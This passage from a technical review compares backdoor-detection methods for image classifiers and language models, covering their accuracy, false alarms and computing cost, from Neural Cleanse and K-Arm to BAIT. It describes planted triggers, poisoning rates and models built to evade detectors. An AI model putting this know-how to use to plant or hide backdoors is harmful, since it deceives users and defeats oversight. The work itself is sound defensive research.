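| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 21% | 28% | 43% |
| TinyImageNet, 40-label subset | 40 | 60% | 90% | not tested |
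| Traffic signs | 43 | 63% | 38% | 33% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 90% | not tested | 47% |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 99% | not tested | 70% |

The predictions assume a threshold of 2. Yang and colleagues used the original settings, but the maximum-margin detection paper used whichever threshold gave Neural Cleanse its best results, so that paper's column does not directly test the predictions.

Yang and colleagues tested only ten models for each rate. Still, three extra labels cannot explain the difference in rates between the 40-label and 43-label datasets, especially since the 40-label dataset had the higher rate.

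A more likely cause is that some labels are naturally easier to force than others. A label is easier to force if the network already mistakes other labels for it, and Yang and colleagues' clean models classified 95 percent of traffic signs correctly but only 66 percent of the TinyImageNet photographs. The penalty that keeps the search away from a label's ordinary features reduced Neural Cleanse's false alarms from 90 to 72 percent of runs on TinyImageNet and from 38 to 26 percent on signs. This offers some support for the explanation, though the penalty did not help on CIFAR-10.

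With few labels, the estimate of the spread can also cause false alarms. A median absolute deviation calculated from ten norms can be too small by chance, which makes ordinary norms look extreme. This may be one reason both groups found more false alarms on CIFAR-10 than the calculation predicts.

Other properties of the norms can prevent false alarms. Wang and colleagues note that norms cannot be negative and are distributed asymmetrically. If the median is 100 and the estimated standard deviation is 55, even a norm of zero would have an index of only 1.8, so Neural Cleanse could not flag any label. A network can also use the same features to recognise several labels, so their scores may be related. This can make at least one false alarm less likely than if the labels were independent.

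The calculation can be far off for a particular model. For Wang and colleagues' face classifiers, which have 1,283 labels, it predicts about 29 false alarms each. The backdoored classifier had 23, which is fairly close, but its clean counterpart had none. Having none would be practically impossible if the norms were independent and normally distributed.

Maximum-margin detection corrects for the number of labels, and its false-alarm rate does not rise steadily with that number. In its inventors' tests, it flagged 4 of 30 clean models on CIFAR-10, 3 of 30 on traffic signs, none of 30 on CIFAR-100 and none of 10 on TinyImageNet. Yang and colleagues found higher rates on the larger datasets, with 14 percent of clean runs flagged on CIFAR-10, 24 percent on traffic signs and 22 percent on the 40-label subset of TinyImageNet. All three rates are well above the intended 5 percent, so the fitted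 distribution was probably wrong for at least some of these models.

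## Which methods cut the cost, and what do they give up?

A detector can save time by abandoning most labels early, doing less computation in each search, or not searching at all. The fastest detectors inspect a model in about a millisecond, but someone must first train a set of example models.

### Abandoning unlikely labels

Wang and colleagues proposed a shortcut for using Neural Cleanse on models with many labels. The detector runs about ten steps of the trigger search for every label, then finishes the search only for the labels with the smallest triggers so far. If a full search takes 1,000 steps per label, a model with 1,000 labels needs a million steps. Running ten steps for every label and finishing the search for the 100 with the smallest triggers takes 109,000 steps, about a ninth as many.

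Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, tried the shortcut on classifiers for ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 labels, and reduced the time per model from 61 hours to 12. The saving was smaller than in the calculation, probably because they continued each early search until it found a working trigger.

The detector may drop the target label too soon. A trigger's size after ten steps depends partly on how quickly the search happened to progress, and it poorly predicts the trigger's final size. Shen and colleagues describe a TrojAI model with 14 labels, of which they kept five to stay within a 600-second time limit. After ten steps, the target label's trigger was still larger than those of most other labels, so the shortcut dropped the target label and the detector missed the backdoor.

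Shen and colleagues' detector, K-Arm, never permanently drops a label once its search has begun. It treats the search as a bandit problem, in which a gambler must divide a limited number of plays between slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler mostly plays the machine that has paid best, but sometimes tries another in case it is better. Each "arm" in K-Arm is a possible backdoor. A model with N labels has N arms for backdoors that work on every source label and N(N − 1) for backdoors with one source label. The total is N², or 529 arms for 23 labels.

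The detector first gives every arm two rounds of optimisation. A round ends when the search finds a smaller trigger that still works on at least 99 percent of the images, or gives up after ten passes over them. From then on the detector optimises one arm per round. It picks an arm at random 30 percent of the time and otherwise picks the one with the highest value of

A = (first trigger size − current size) / time spent + β / current size,

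where β is 100,000. (The paper prints the subtraction the other way round, which would penalise progress and is presumably a slip.) The first term favours arms whose triggers are shrinking quickly, and the second favours arms whose triggers are already small. A clean label's trigger may shrink fast at first, but once it stops shrinking, the label's value falls and the target gets its turn.

Shen and colleagues tracked trigger sizes in 100 backdoored models from each of four TrojAI rounds. The target label had the smallest trigger in 60 to 70 percent of the models after two rounds of optimisation, and in about 90 percent by the end. The early figure exaggerates the weakness of the Neural Cleanse shortcut, which keeps several labels and so doesn't need the target to rank first. But K-Arm also fails to rank the target first in about one model in ten, even at the end of optimisation.

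The first two rounds still cover every arm, which is slow when there are thousands, so K-Arm can first screen the arms by running clean images through the network, without optimisation. For backdoors that work on every source label, it keeps a label only if the network ranks it in the top 25 percent for at least 65 percent of the images. The reasoning is that poisoned training images still contain the ordinary features of their true labels, so the network learns to associate those features weakly with the target, even when the trigger is absent. At most 38 percent of labels can pass this test, because only a quarter of them can rank that high for any one image. On ImageNet, the screening reduced 1,000 labels to 20.

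K-Arm's last addition deals with classes that look alike. If two traffic signs are similar, a small pattern can make the model classify either one as the other, whereas a planted trigger usually works in only one direction. K-Arm therefore also searches for a trigger in the reverse direction and favours pairs for which the two results differ.

The table gives average results for three TrojAI rounds, and for 14 ImageNet models of which half had backdoors.

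| Method | TrojAI: correct verdicts | TrojAI: time per model | ImageNet: correct verdicts | ImageNet: time per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse, full search | 57% | about 9 hours | 71% | 61 hours |
| Neural Cleanse with shortcut | 55% | 58 minutes | 64% | 12 hours |
| K-Arm | 79% | 30 minutes | 88% | 5 hours |
| K-Arm with screening | 78% | 2.3 minutes | 100% | 3.7 minutes |
| K-Arm with screening and reverse search | 90% | 4.6 minutes | not tested | not tested |

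The shortcut made Neural Cleanse only slightly less accurate, so dropped target labels cannot explain most of the detector's errors. Shen and colleagues attribute many of them to the full search, which keeps shrinking the triggers of clean labels until some look planted. If they are right, spending less time on clean labels also prevents false alarms.

Part of K-Arm's advantage may come from its decision rule. K-Arm spends different amounts of optimization on different labels, so their trigger sizes can't be compared fairly. Instead, it flags a model if the smallest trigger has a norm below a fixed threshold, which is 300 for TrojAI models. The mask has a separate entry for each colour channel, so this corresponds to a solid patch of about 10 by 10 pixels. Shen and colleagues tested the effect of this and other settings on 40 models from one TrojAI round. A user with differently sized images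 would have to find a new threshold, and a large trigger could exceed it and be missed.

Results on TrojAI's hidden test models are stronger evidence, because the evaluators ran the detector themselves. K-Arm had an ROC-AUC of 0.90 or 0.91 in each of the first four rounds and took between 201 and 290 seconds per model. But its detection rate fell from 100 percent to as low as 40 percent when Shen and colleagues trained ten CIFAR-10 models specifically to get past its screening step. Those models also became much less accurate on ordinary images.

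### One search for all labels

An all-to-one trigger makes a network give nearly the same output for every image. Harikumar, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks*, search for a patch with this effect without specifying which label the images should receive. If x′ is an image with the candidate patch and f(x′) is the list of probabilities that the network gives each label, the search minimises

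Σ ‖f(x′ⱼ) − f(x′ₖ)‖ + λ·|α|

over all pairs of images j and k. Here α is the opacity of the patch at each pixel, so the second term favours a small patch. No label appears in the formula, so a single search covers all of them. The images don't need labels either.

The detector then applies the patch to the images and calculates the entropy of the network's predictions,

H = −Σ pᵢ·log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of images that receive label i. The entropy is zero if every image gets the same label and 3.32 if ten labels are equally common. Suppose a trigger works on at least a share 1 − δ of the images. The entropy for C labels is then at most

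−(1 − δ)·log₂(1 − δ) − δ·log₂(δ / (C − 1)).

With δ at 1 percent, the thresholds are 0.11 for CIFAR-10 and 0.13 for traffic signs. A model below the threshold for its dataset counts as backdoored.

Harikumar and colleagues tested 50 clean and 50 backdoored models on each dataset and classified all of them correctly. The highest entropy for a backdoored model was 0.011, and the lowest for a clean one was 2.55, so even a much looser threshold would have worked. Neural Cleanse had an F1 of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.68 on traffic signs. It caught every backdoored model, giving each an anomaly index above 2, so these scores correspond to about 4 false alarms among the 50 clean models on CIFAR-10 and 47 among the 50 on traffic signs.

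The single search took about 12 minutes per traffic-sign model, compared with over 54 minutes for Neural Cleanse's 43 searches. The method was therefore only about 4.5 times faster, because its one search took nearly ten times as long as the average Neural Cleanse search. If that ratio held for other datasets, the method would save almost no time on a model with ten labels but a great deal on one with 1,000.

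The main drawback is that the method can miss other kinds of backdoor. If a trigger turned automobiles into trucks and left the other CIFAR-10 labels alone, even the exact trigger would give predictions with an entropy of 3.12, far above the threshold. An all-to-all trigger would give the maximum, 3.32. Harikumar and colleagues leave models with several targets to future work. Their tests were also fairly easy, with a small network, square patches, a poisoning rate of 10 percent and the same target label in every backdoored model for a dataset. The label that most images receive would identify the target, but they do not measure how accurately it does so.

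### Cheaper searches

Maximum-margin detection still searches every label, but each search optimises one image instead of one trigger for many images. Let g_c(x) be the network's raw score for label c on an image x, before it converts the scores into probabilities. The method looks for the image that maximises

g_c(x) − max g_k(x), with the maximum taken over all labels k other than c.

For each label, the detector starts from a random image and changes the pixels by gradient steps to increase the margin, keeping them in the valid range and stopping when the margin barely improves. It repeats this from 30 random starts and keeps the best result. It then tests the largest margin across all labels against a Gamma distribution fitted to the other labels' margins. If it flags the model, it names the label with the largest margin as the target.

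*MM-BD* explains why a target should have a large margin with a simple linear classifier. Suppose training has made the classifier correct on every training image by a margin of at least τ. A clean image x of source label s then scores at least τ higher for s than for the target t. The same image with an added trigger v has the label t in the training set, so it scores at least τ higher for t than for s. In a linear classifier, the score of x + v is the score of x plus the score of v. The trigger must therefore first cancel the original lead of τ and then create a new one, which gives

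g_t(v) − g_s(v) ≥ 2τ.

The argument shows that the trigger pushes strongly towards the target, but it does not rule out equally large margins for clean labels. *MM-BD* acknowledges that very uneven numbers of training images per label could have a similar effect and cause false alarms.

In *MM-BD*'s own timings, the method was 7 to 22 times as fast as Neural Cleanse:

| Dataset | Labels | Neural Cleanse | Maximum margin |
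|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 308 s | 27 s |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 413 s | 37 s |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 800 s | 115 s |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 11,227 s | 503 s |

The method still loops over the labels and still requires the computation to run a large network. When Yu and colleagues re-tested it, it took half an hour per TinyImageNet model.

The method also does not reconstruct the trigger. It finds an image that scores high for the target label, but stamping that image on others is not a way to reproduce the attack. Repairing the model requires another technique. *MM-BD* proposes one, but it needs clean images, which the detector does not.

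MM-BD's accuracy depends on how strongly the network has learned the trigger. In attacks that keep the correct labels on altered images, *MM-BD* reports detecting only 1 of 10 models at a poisoning rate of 0.4 percent, but the trigger worked just 11 percent of the time, so those misses matter little. At 1.5 percent, the trigger worked 65 percent of the time and the method still missed 4 of 10 models. At 25 percent, it detected all 10. On other kinds of data, the method classified all 20 speech models correctly, but only 7 of 10 backdoored and 8 of 10 clean models that classify three-dimensional point clouds.

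*CLIP-Inspector* combines a margin of this kind with trigger inversion. It examines CLIP models that a provider has adapted by prompt tuning, which leaves the image and text networks unchanged and trains a small extra network to adjust the text prompt for each picture. For each candidate label, it searches for one pattern that raises the label's score above every other label's on many unrelated pictures. The pattern can change each colour value by at most 4 out of 255.

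For each candidate label, the search makes one pass over 1,000 pictures in 32 steps, so 50 labels take 1,600 steps with no restarts. The detector then measures how often each label's pattern works on other pictures and the loss during the search. It converts both into standard deviations from the average across labels, subtracts the second from the first, and standardises the result. It flags the model if any label scores at least 2.

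This threshold does not change with the number of labels. If the scores of 50 clean labels were independent and normally distributed, at least one would reach 2 in about 68 percent of clean models. *CLIP-Inspector* recommends using a small set of models known to be clean or backdoored to choose the threshold, when the user has such a set, but this adds to the preparation.

The detector classified 47 of 50 models correctly. For each of ten datasets, the test set had one clean model and four backdoored ones, each made with a different attack, so flagging every model would get 40 right. The detector's ROC-AUC of 0.973 is more informative. An adapted version of Neural Cleanse scored 0.495, and Pixel Backdoor, another inversion method, scored 0.687. Both look for triggers that change few pixels, and they do poorly when the trigger is a faint change to the whole picture.

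Part of the saving comes from searching only a short list of candidate labels, which always included the true target in the experiments. A user of a model with 1,000 labels would have to either search them all, which takes 20 times as much computation as searching 50, or choose 50 and risk leaving out the target.

### Reading the final layer

Yu and colleagues' detector, DFBScanner, examines only the weights and biases of the final layer, without doing any optimisation or running images through the network.

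Backdoors change these values in different ways in different networks, so DFBScanner calculates 12 basic indicators for each label. Four describe the distribution of the weights, such as their mean and variance, three measure the weights' overall size, and three use the bias, alone or added to the weights. The last two measure how much a label's weights differ from those of other labels and how certain the network appears to be about the label. For each indicator, the method also calculates four measures of how far a label lies from the rest, which makes 60 indicators. Two combinations of the mean weight and the bias bring the total to 62.

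DFBScanner averages the chosen indicators to get one score per label. The decision then has two stages:

1. It compares the list of scores with the average list for clean models, using cosine similarity. If the similarity is below a threshold, it flags the model.
2. If it has flagged the model, it names the label with the highest score as the target.

Suppose clean models with four labels have average scores of 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5. A model with scores of 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0 has a similarity of 0.945 to this average, while a typical clean model might have 0.998. A threshold of 0.97 would flag the first model, and the second stage would identify the fourth label.

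The first stage accounts for labels that naturally have high scores, but the second does not. Suppose instead that the third label averages 0.9 in clean models, and that a backdoor raises the second label's score from 0.4 to 0.85. The similarity is then 0.955, so the method flags the model, but the third label still has the highest score, so the method names the wrong target. Yu and colleagues do not report how often the complete method names the right target, only how often single indicators do. On 780 backdoored models, the best indicator was right for 67 percent of CIFAR-10 models, 94 percent of traffic-sign models and 89 percent of TinyImageNet models.

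In the main comparison, DFBScanner flagged 97.17 percent of backdoored models and 0.95 percent of clean ones (4.19 percent on the full collection). It took about a millisecond per model on an ordinary processor, and about 5 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer.

The method takes a millisecond only when it uses the best few indicators, which Yu and colleagues chose for each combination of dataset and architecture. With all 62 indicators, it still flagged 95.92 percent of backdoored models and 4.23 percent of clean ones, but took 728 milliseconds on average. The average time rose from 11 milliseconds for ten labels to 2.8 seconds for 200, probably because one indicator compares every label's weights with every other label's. Choosing indicators made the method almost 700 times as fast and reduced false alarms, but barely changed the true-positive rate.

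DFBScanner examines only the final layer, so it misses some backdoors. On CIFAR-10, it caught every backdoored ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet model but only 80 percent of VGG-16 models and 66 percent of models using a small convolutional network. Yu and colleagues suggest that the last two architectures spread the traces over several layers. They also built backdoored models designed to leave few traces in the final layer. In the harder of two such tests, the detection rate fell to 12 percent on CIFAR-10 and 2.5 percent on traffic signs, though the backdoors in those models were somewhat less effective. A user who expects attackers to know how DFBScanner works would need a second method that examines the rest of the network.

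### Learning from example models

With a classifier trained on example models, most of the computation also happens before the inspection. The linear weight classifier of Huster and colleagues takes a model's weights as input. Because a network can have hundreds of millions of weights, the method first finds the 25 groups, roughly one per layer, that best separate clean from backdoored example models. From these groups, it keeps the 1,000 weights that best separate the example models, each judged on its own. Logistic regression then uses these weights to estimate the probability that a model has a backdoor.

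Huster and colleagues found that the method generally needs about 50 example models of the same architecture. In a TrojAI language round, they had only about 23 for each combination of task and architecture, and many of the classifiers performed poorly. With extra examples from the test set, the average ROC-AUC was 0.77.

The order of the weights matters as much as the number of examples. For models trained from random starting weights, sorting each group of weights by size raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on digit classifiers and from 0.44 to 0.90 on traffic-sign classifiers from the Trojan Detection Challenge. For fine-tuned ResNet models in a TrojAI round, sorting lowered it from 1.00 to 0.80. A user therefore has to know how the model was trained, or test the detector on examples with and without sorting.

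The classifier can detect some triggers it was not trained on. When Huster and colleagues trained it on clothing classifiers with one trigger and tested it on ones with a different trigger, the sorted version had an ROC-AUC between 0.83 and 1.00. But in a TrojAI object-detection round whose test models differed from the training models, it scored 0.52, about the same as guessing, while the best rival scored 0.93 using a form of trigger inversion. The classifier also reports only whether a model has a backdoor, not the target label or the trigger.

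MNTD, the older classifier from the Trojan Detection Challenge, learns from how example networks respond to inputs. *MM-BD* reports that preparing it for CIFAR-10 took 32 hours, after which inspecting a model took almost no time. MNTD caught 83 percent of models with a small patch trigger but at most 10 percent of those with a single altered pixel, a kind of trigger it was not designed for. It also flagged 27 percent of clean models.

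### When the preparation pays off

Let F be the time spent on preparation, f the time the prepared detector takes per model, and s the time a slower detector takes without preparation. The preparation saves time overall once the number of inspected models exceeds

F / (s − f).

*MM-BD* reports CIFAR-10 running times for MNTD, Neural Cleanse and maximum-margin detection on the same hardware. MNTD takes 32 hours to set up, so it becomes faster overall than Neural Cleanse (308 seconds per model) after 374 models, and faster than maximum-margin detection (27 seconds per model) only after about 4,200.

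DFBScanner's preparation used 160 clean and 864 backdoored models. These covered 18 combinations of dataset and architecture, so a user with one combination would need about 57. Yu and colleagues do not give the training time. If a CIFAR-10 model takes half an hour and a TinyImageNet model five hours, the preparation takes 28.5 and 285 hours, and pays off after these numbers of models:

| Slower detector | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
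|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 268 | 12 or fewer |
| Maximum margin | about 6,300 | 567 |

The figures for a linear weight classifier would be slightly lower, since it needs about 50 examples. All the inspected models must have the same labels and architecture as the examples. A platform that checks thousands of versions of one popular classifier could soon make up for the initial computation, but a company that buys three different models a year would be better off with a slow detector.

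A smaller set of examples may be enough. Yu and colleagues repeated the preparation with 150 backdoored models instead of 864, one for each combination of attack, architecture and dataset. The true-positive rate changed by less than one percentage point on every dataset. Using about 17 examples per architecture and dataset instead of 57 would reduce the numbers in the table by 70 percent. When they left out half of the attacks for each architecture and dataset in another test, the true-positive rate fell by at most two points.

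A user who has many models for the same task may be able to avoid most of the preparation by comparing them with each other. Yu and colleagues mixed up to three backdoored models per combination with the clean ones and flagged those whose scores differed most from the rest. With three per combination, they caught 51 of 54 backdoored models and flagged none of 382 clean ones. They explain how they replaced the threshold and the average clean scores, but not how they chose the indicators, so some preparation may remain. The approach also requires most of the models to be clean.

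The calculation favors the slower detectors in one respect, because it leaves out the preparation they may need. A user who resets these detectors' thresholds for a new dataset or architecture, as Yu and colleagues did, has to obtain example models as well as run a slow inspection.

The last table compares what the methods require and what work remains for each inspected model. "Example models" are models already known to be clean or backdoored. Unless stated otherwise, they have the same labels and architecture as the inspected model.

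| Method | Needs | Reports | Remaining cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse with shortcut | Clean labelled images | Verdict, target, trigger | Short search for every label, full search for some |
| K-Arm with screening | Clean labelled images, a size threshold | Verdict, target, source label if there is only one, trigger | Searches for the arms that pass |
| Harikumar and colleagues | Clean unlabelled images | Verdict, trigger; target not scored | One long search |
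| Maximum margin | No images | Verdict, target | 30 short searches for every label |
| CLIP-Inspector | Unrelated pictures, a list of candidate labels | Verdict, target, trigger | 32 steps for every candidate |
| DFBScanner | Final-layer weights, about 17 to 57 example models | Verdict, target | About 1 ms, plus new examples for each task and architecture |
| Linear weight classifier | All weights, about 50 example models of the same architecture | Verdict | New examples when the kind of model or backdoor changes |
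| MNTD | Clean images, many example models | Verdict | Almost none per model, but 32 hours of preparation for CIFAR-10 |

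## What happens as models grow to the size of language models?

Trigger inversion is harder on large language models. Each pass through a network with billions of parameters takes more computation, though the amount is manageable for models with a few billion. A far bigger obstacle is that these models write free text, so an attacker can choose any text as the target and the defender has no short list of labels to search.

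A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. On a forward pass, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, and working back to the input takes about as many again. An input gradient therefore costs roughly 4 operations per parameter per token. Suppose a defender wants to know whether some trigger can force one particular target in a model with 8 billion parameters. If the search takes 500 steps on 20 prompts (input texts) of 100 tokens each, the total is

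4 × 8 billion × 20 × 100 × 500 = 3.2 × 10¹⁶ operations.

A processor that sustains 1.5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 3.6 minutes. The table extends the calculation to other model sizes and numbers of targets:

| Parameters | One target | Seven targets | 150,000 one-token targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270 million | 7 seconds | 50 seconds | 12 days |
| 8 billion | 3.6 minutes | 25 minutes | 1 year |
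| 14 billion | 6.2 minutes | 44 minutes | 1.8 years |
| 70 billion | 31 minutes | 3.6 hours | 9 years |

Searching the 8-billion-parameter model would take 25 minutes if it had only seven possible answers, about a third of the time Neural Cleanse took on traffic-sign classifiers in Yu and colleagues' tests. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, trying every one-token target would take a year, and trying every two-token target would take about 150,000 years. A model with ten times as many parameters takes ten times as long to search, but each extra token in the target multiplies the time by 150,000.

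### Language models with a fixed set of answers

*CSO-LLM* avoids the problem of free text by treating the language model as a classifier. The model might label a film review "positive" or "negative", or name the topic of a question, and each permitted answer is a single token. The defender uses the model and a small set of clean examples to search for a trigger for each answer in turn.

This makes the list of targets short, but there are still 150,000ᵏ possible triggers of k tokens, or over 3 quadrillion for k = 3. Tokens are also discrete, so an optimiser cannot change one slightly and still have a valid token, as it can with the brightness of a pixel.

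Words that naturally suggest the target answer can also mislead detectors. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Flan-T5-small, a small language model, on film reviews and planted the trigger "Tell me seriously", which made the model call every negative test review positive. They then measured each token's margin, which is how far it raises the probability of the target answer above that of the correct one, averaged over clean reviews. "Effective" and "adept" were among the top tokens for "positive", while "seriously" ranked 830th out of about 30,000. The top token for "negative", "bland", had a larger margin than any token for "positive", so a detector that compared these margins would have named the wrong target.

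Filtering out positive words is difficult because the model's own predictions don't reliably identify which words to remove. Given only the word "seriously", which is part of the trigger, the backdoored model assigned "positive" a probability of at least 98 percent, so a strict filter would remove that word.

The detector instead adapts class subspace orthogonalization, the penalty that keeps a search away from a label's ordinary features. Let φ(x) be the model's internal features for a prompt x, measured at the last token in one layer, and let x + z be the prompt with a candidate trigger z. The penalty is

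C(z) = average of cos(φ(x + z) − φ(x), φ(x′) − φ(x)),

where x is a clean prompt with some other answer and x′ is a clean prompt with the target answer. The penalty is high if the trigger moves a negative review towards the features of ordinary positive reviews. "Effective" does this, but "Tell me seriously" moves the features slightly the other way. The search minimises

−margin(z) + λ·C(z).

With λ at 50, "seriously" rose from 830th place to second, while "Effective" fell from first to 2,354th. (Some of the ranks printed for other words do not follow from their printed scores, so small differences in rank mean little.)

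The detector builds triggers by greedy search. It scores each token on its own and keeps the best 20, then tries adding every token to each of them, in every possible position, and keeps the best 20 pairs. It continues until another token barely improves the score. Searching up to three tokens is equivalent to 101 scans of the vocabulary (1 + 20 × (2 + 3)). For the Qwen3 models, the researchers searched only the roughly 58,000 English tokens, so such a search covers about 5.9 million candidates per answer, compared with 195 trillion possible three-token triggers.

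A faster version uses gradient descent to search over embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. The result may not match any real token, so this version can detect a backdoor and identify the target but cannot recover the trigger.

The tests used four models and two classification tasks, film reviews with two possible answers and question topics with seven. The table covers the higher of two poisoning rates. Except in the last column, each cell gives the number of backdoored models detected with the right target, out of 40, followed by the number of clean models flagged, out of 10. PICCOLO is the older trigger-inversion method for text. The last column shows how many tokens of "Tell me seriously" the greedy search recovered, out of 60 across 20 models.

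| Model | Task | Greedy search | Embedding search | PICCOLO | Trigger tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-small | Reviews | 39 / 0 | 39 / 1 | 31 / 0 | 57 |
| Flan-T5-small | Topics | 38 / 0 | 35 / 0 | 19 / 2 | 55 |
| Flan-T5-large | Reviews | 37 / 2 | 32 / 1 | 27 / 6 | 58 |
| Flan-T5-large | Topics | 37 / 1 | 35 / 3 | 8 / 0 | 57 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Reviews | 39 / 1 | 39 / 1 | 37 / 0 | 55 |
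| Qwen3-0.6B | Topics | 40 / 0 | 34 / 1 | 7 / 0 | 59 |
| Qwen3-4B | Reviews | 37 / 0 | 32 / 1 | 25 / 0 | 55 |
| Qwen3-4B | Topics | 38 / 1 | 35 / 2 | 1 / 0 | 55 |

Overall, the greedy search had a joint detection rate of 95 percent and a false-positive rate of 6 percent, compared with 88 and 12.5 percent for the embedding search. PICCOLO detected 75 percent of backdoored review models but only 22 percent of backdoored topic models. Accuracy fell at lower poisoning rates. In the four combinations of model and task tested at both poisoning rates, the greedy search detected 97 percent of backdoored models at the higher rate and 89 percent at the lower one.

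These results cover only two triggers, the phrase and the rare token "mb". The ten models in each group differ only in the random sample of training data, so they show that the method works repeatedly on these two triggers but provide little evidence about others. The backdoors in each task also shared one target label, "positive" for reviews and "politics" for topics.

The greedy search without the penalty flagged 76 of the 80 clean models but detected only 8 of the 320 backdoored ones. The fixed targets may explain this odd result. If the search flagged backdoored models as often as clean ones, it must have named the wrong answer almost every time, which is far worse than guessing. A detector that favours "negative" would do this, and would have scored much better if the attackers had targeted "negative".

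On one A100 GPU, the greedy search took 1,400 minutes (about 23 hours) to inspect a Qwen3-0.6B review model, compared with 60 minutes for PICCOLO and 20 minutes for the embedding search. If the time grew in proportion to the number of answers and parameters, the greedy search would take about 23 days for a Qwen3-4B topic model. The researchers tested 50 such models, so either the time grew more slowly than that or they had many GPUs.

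The defender also has to choose λ and the layer beforehand. This involves making 20 copies of the inspected model, fine-tuning half of them on clean data and planting a known backdoor in the other half. The method avoids the need for clean models from elsewhere, but running the embedding search on 20 copies at 20 minutes each would take almost 7 hours for every value of λ tried, in addition to the training.

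The penalty can also cause the detector to miss a backdoor whose trigger consists of words typical of the target answer. Both versions missed all ten models with one such trigger. Many other positive words also partly activated those backdoors, so the backdoors were less selective and easier to notice in use.

The biggest restriction is that the method needs a fixed set of answers. A language model with a backdoor might insult the user, recommend a political candidate or write insecure code, and a defender cannot list all the harmful texts in advance. *CSO-LLM* suggests that the method would extend naturally to a fixed list of longer answers, but leaves arbitrary text to future work.

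### TrojAI's experience with large language models

TrojAI was able to start work on large language models after Meta released LLaMA, one of the first with openly available weights, in February 2023. Reese and colleagues conclude that these models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". They attribute this to the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of newer triggers, which can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase.

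Weight analysis avoids the search through texts, but Reese and colleagues found that it works much less well on large, complex models, where a backdoor's traces become statistically insignificant. To see how this can happen, suppose a backdoor shifts the same number of weights by the same amount in a small model and a large one, and a detector adds up all the weights. The total shift stays the same, but the random variation in the sum grows with the square root of the number of weights. Going from 11 million weights, about the size of ResNet-18, to 8 billion would make the backdoor's effect 27 times smaller relative to the random variation. The drop would be much smaller if the detector examined only the relevant weights.

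Reese and colleagues say that trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in the programme, especially as models grew in the later rounds, but that it was also computationally intensive.

Four teams reached a perfect ROC-AUC in a language-model round, but the official test in that round included only backdoors with reliable triggers. The result shows that good detectors can find strong backdoors of a known general type. It is compatible with the pessimistic view that searching every possible trigger and target is infeasible.

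### Searching for the target text

One of the teams with a perfect score came from Purdue University. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that searches for the attacker's target text instead of the trigger.

Shen and colleagues first show why an ordinary search over possible targets fails. A short sentence praising a candidate may be seven tokens long, and LLaMA2-7B's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3.4 × 10³¹ sequences of that length. A defender could instead search for the trigger and target together, looking for a trigger that makes the model give the same response to different prompts. Shen and colleagues tried this on a backdoored LLaMA2-7B with four optimisation methods. After 1,000 steps, all four had a loss of around 4.5, whereas the real trigger and target had a loss of 0.1. In a larger test, five inversion methods adapted in this way had an average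 ROC-AUC of 0.61, not much better than guessing.

BAIT exploits the fact that language models learn to predict each token from the ones before it. A model trained to answer a trigger with a fixed sentence also learns to predict the sentence's later words from its earlier ones. If the sentence rarely occurs in ordinary training data, almost every training example that begins with its first few words is poisoned. Given those words, the model will therefore tend to complete the sentence even without the trigger.

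Shen and colleagues derive a lower bound for this effect. Let α be the probability that the model produces the whole target of m tokens when the trigger is present. Let Q(t) be the average probability of the target's t-th token when an ordinary prompt is followed by the first t − 1 target tokens. If poisoned examples are far more common than accidental occurrences of the target, the bound is approximately

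Q(t) ≥ α^((t + 1)/m).

When α is 0.8 and the target is ten tokens long, each token from the second onwards has a probability of at least 0.78. The full formula includes the poisoning rate, which hardly affects the result under this condition.

The detector therefore needs to guess only the first token. For each token in the vocabulary, it adds the token to 20 clean prompts and averages the model's predictions for the next token. It then extends the text one token at a time and scores the result by the average probability of its tokens. A high score means the model continues the same way whatever the prompt, which is evidence of a backdoor.

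The bound is less reliable when the target begins with common words, and 20 prompts give only a rough average. In one backdoored model, the target was a threat beginning "We have". With 20 prompts, the average probability after "We" was 0.17 for "have" and 0.26 for "are", so a search that always took the most likely token produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer". With 300 prompts, the probability of "have" settled at about 0.68, and the search would have chosen correctly.

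BAIT reduces such errors without using more prompts by checking the entropy of the averaged predictions. If the entropy is low, one token is clearly the most likely, and the detector selects it. If it is moderate, the detector tries the few most likely tokens and looks one step ahead before choosing. If it is high, the predictions differ so much across prompts that the detector abandons that starting token.

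The number of searches now depends on the size of the vocabulary. Gemma-7B's vocabulary has 256,000 tokens, and checking five tokens at every step took over 4,000 seconds, or about 16 milliseconds per starting token. The entropy rule is meant to reduce this time by limiting the extra checks to uncertain steps. BAIT needs only the model's output probabilities, not its gradients, so a user can run it on a closed model if the provider reveals those probabilities.

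Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 language models, 3 of them closed, with six kinds of attack. Its average ROC-AUC was 0.98, and it came first in TrojAI's round 19 with 1.00. It did much better than the adapted inversion methods, but it has the advantage of being designed for backdoors with one fixed target text. If a trigger makes the model write insecure code, each response can be different, and there may be no single sequence for BAIT to find.

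### Searching the model's memory

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a Microsoft scanner that tries to make the model reveal its own trigger. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the researchers found that backdoored models often repeat poisoned examples, with the trigger included. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs under different sampling settings.
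2. It groups similar outputs and extracts strings that recur within the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into candidate triggers, adds each candidate to ordinary prompts and scores its effect on the model. It keeps the ten best.
4. It compares the model's responses with and without each of the ten, and flags the model if any candidate changes them enough.

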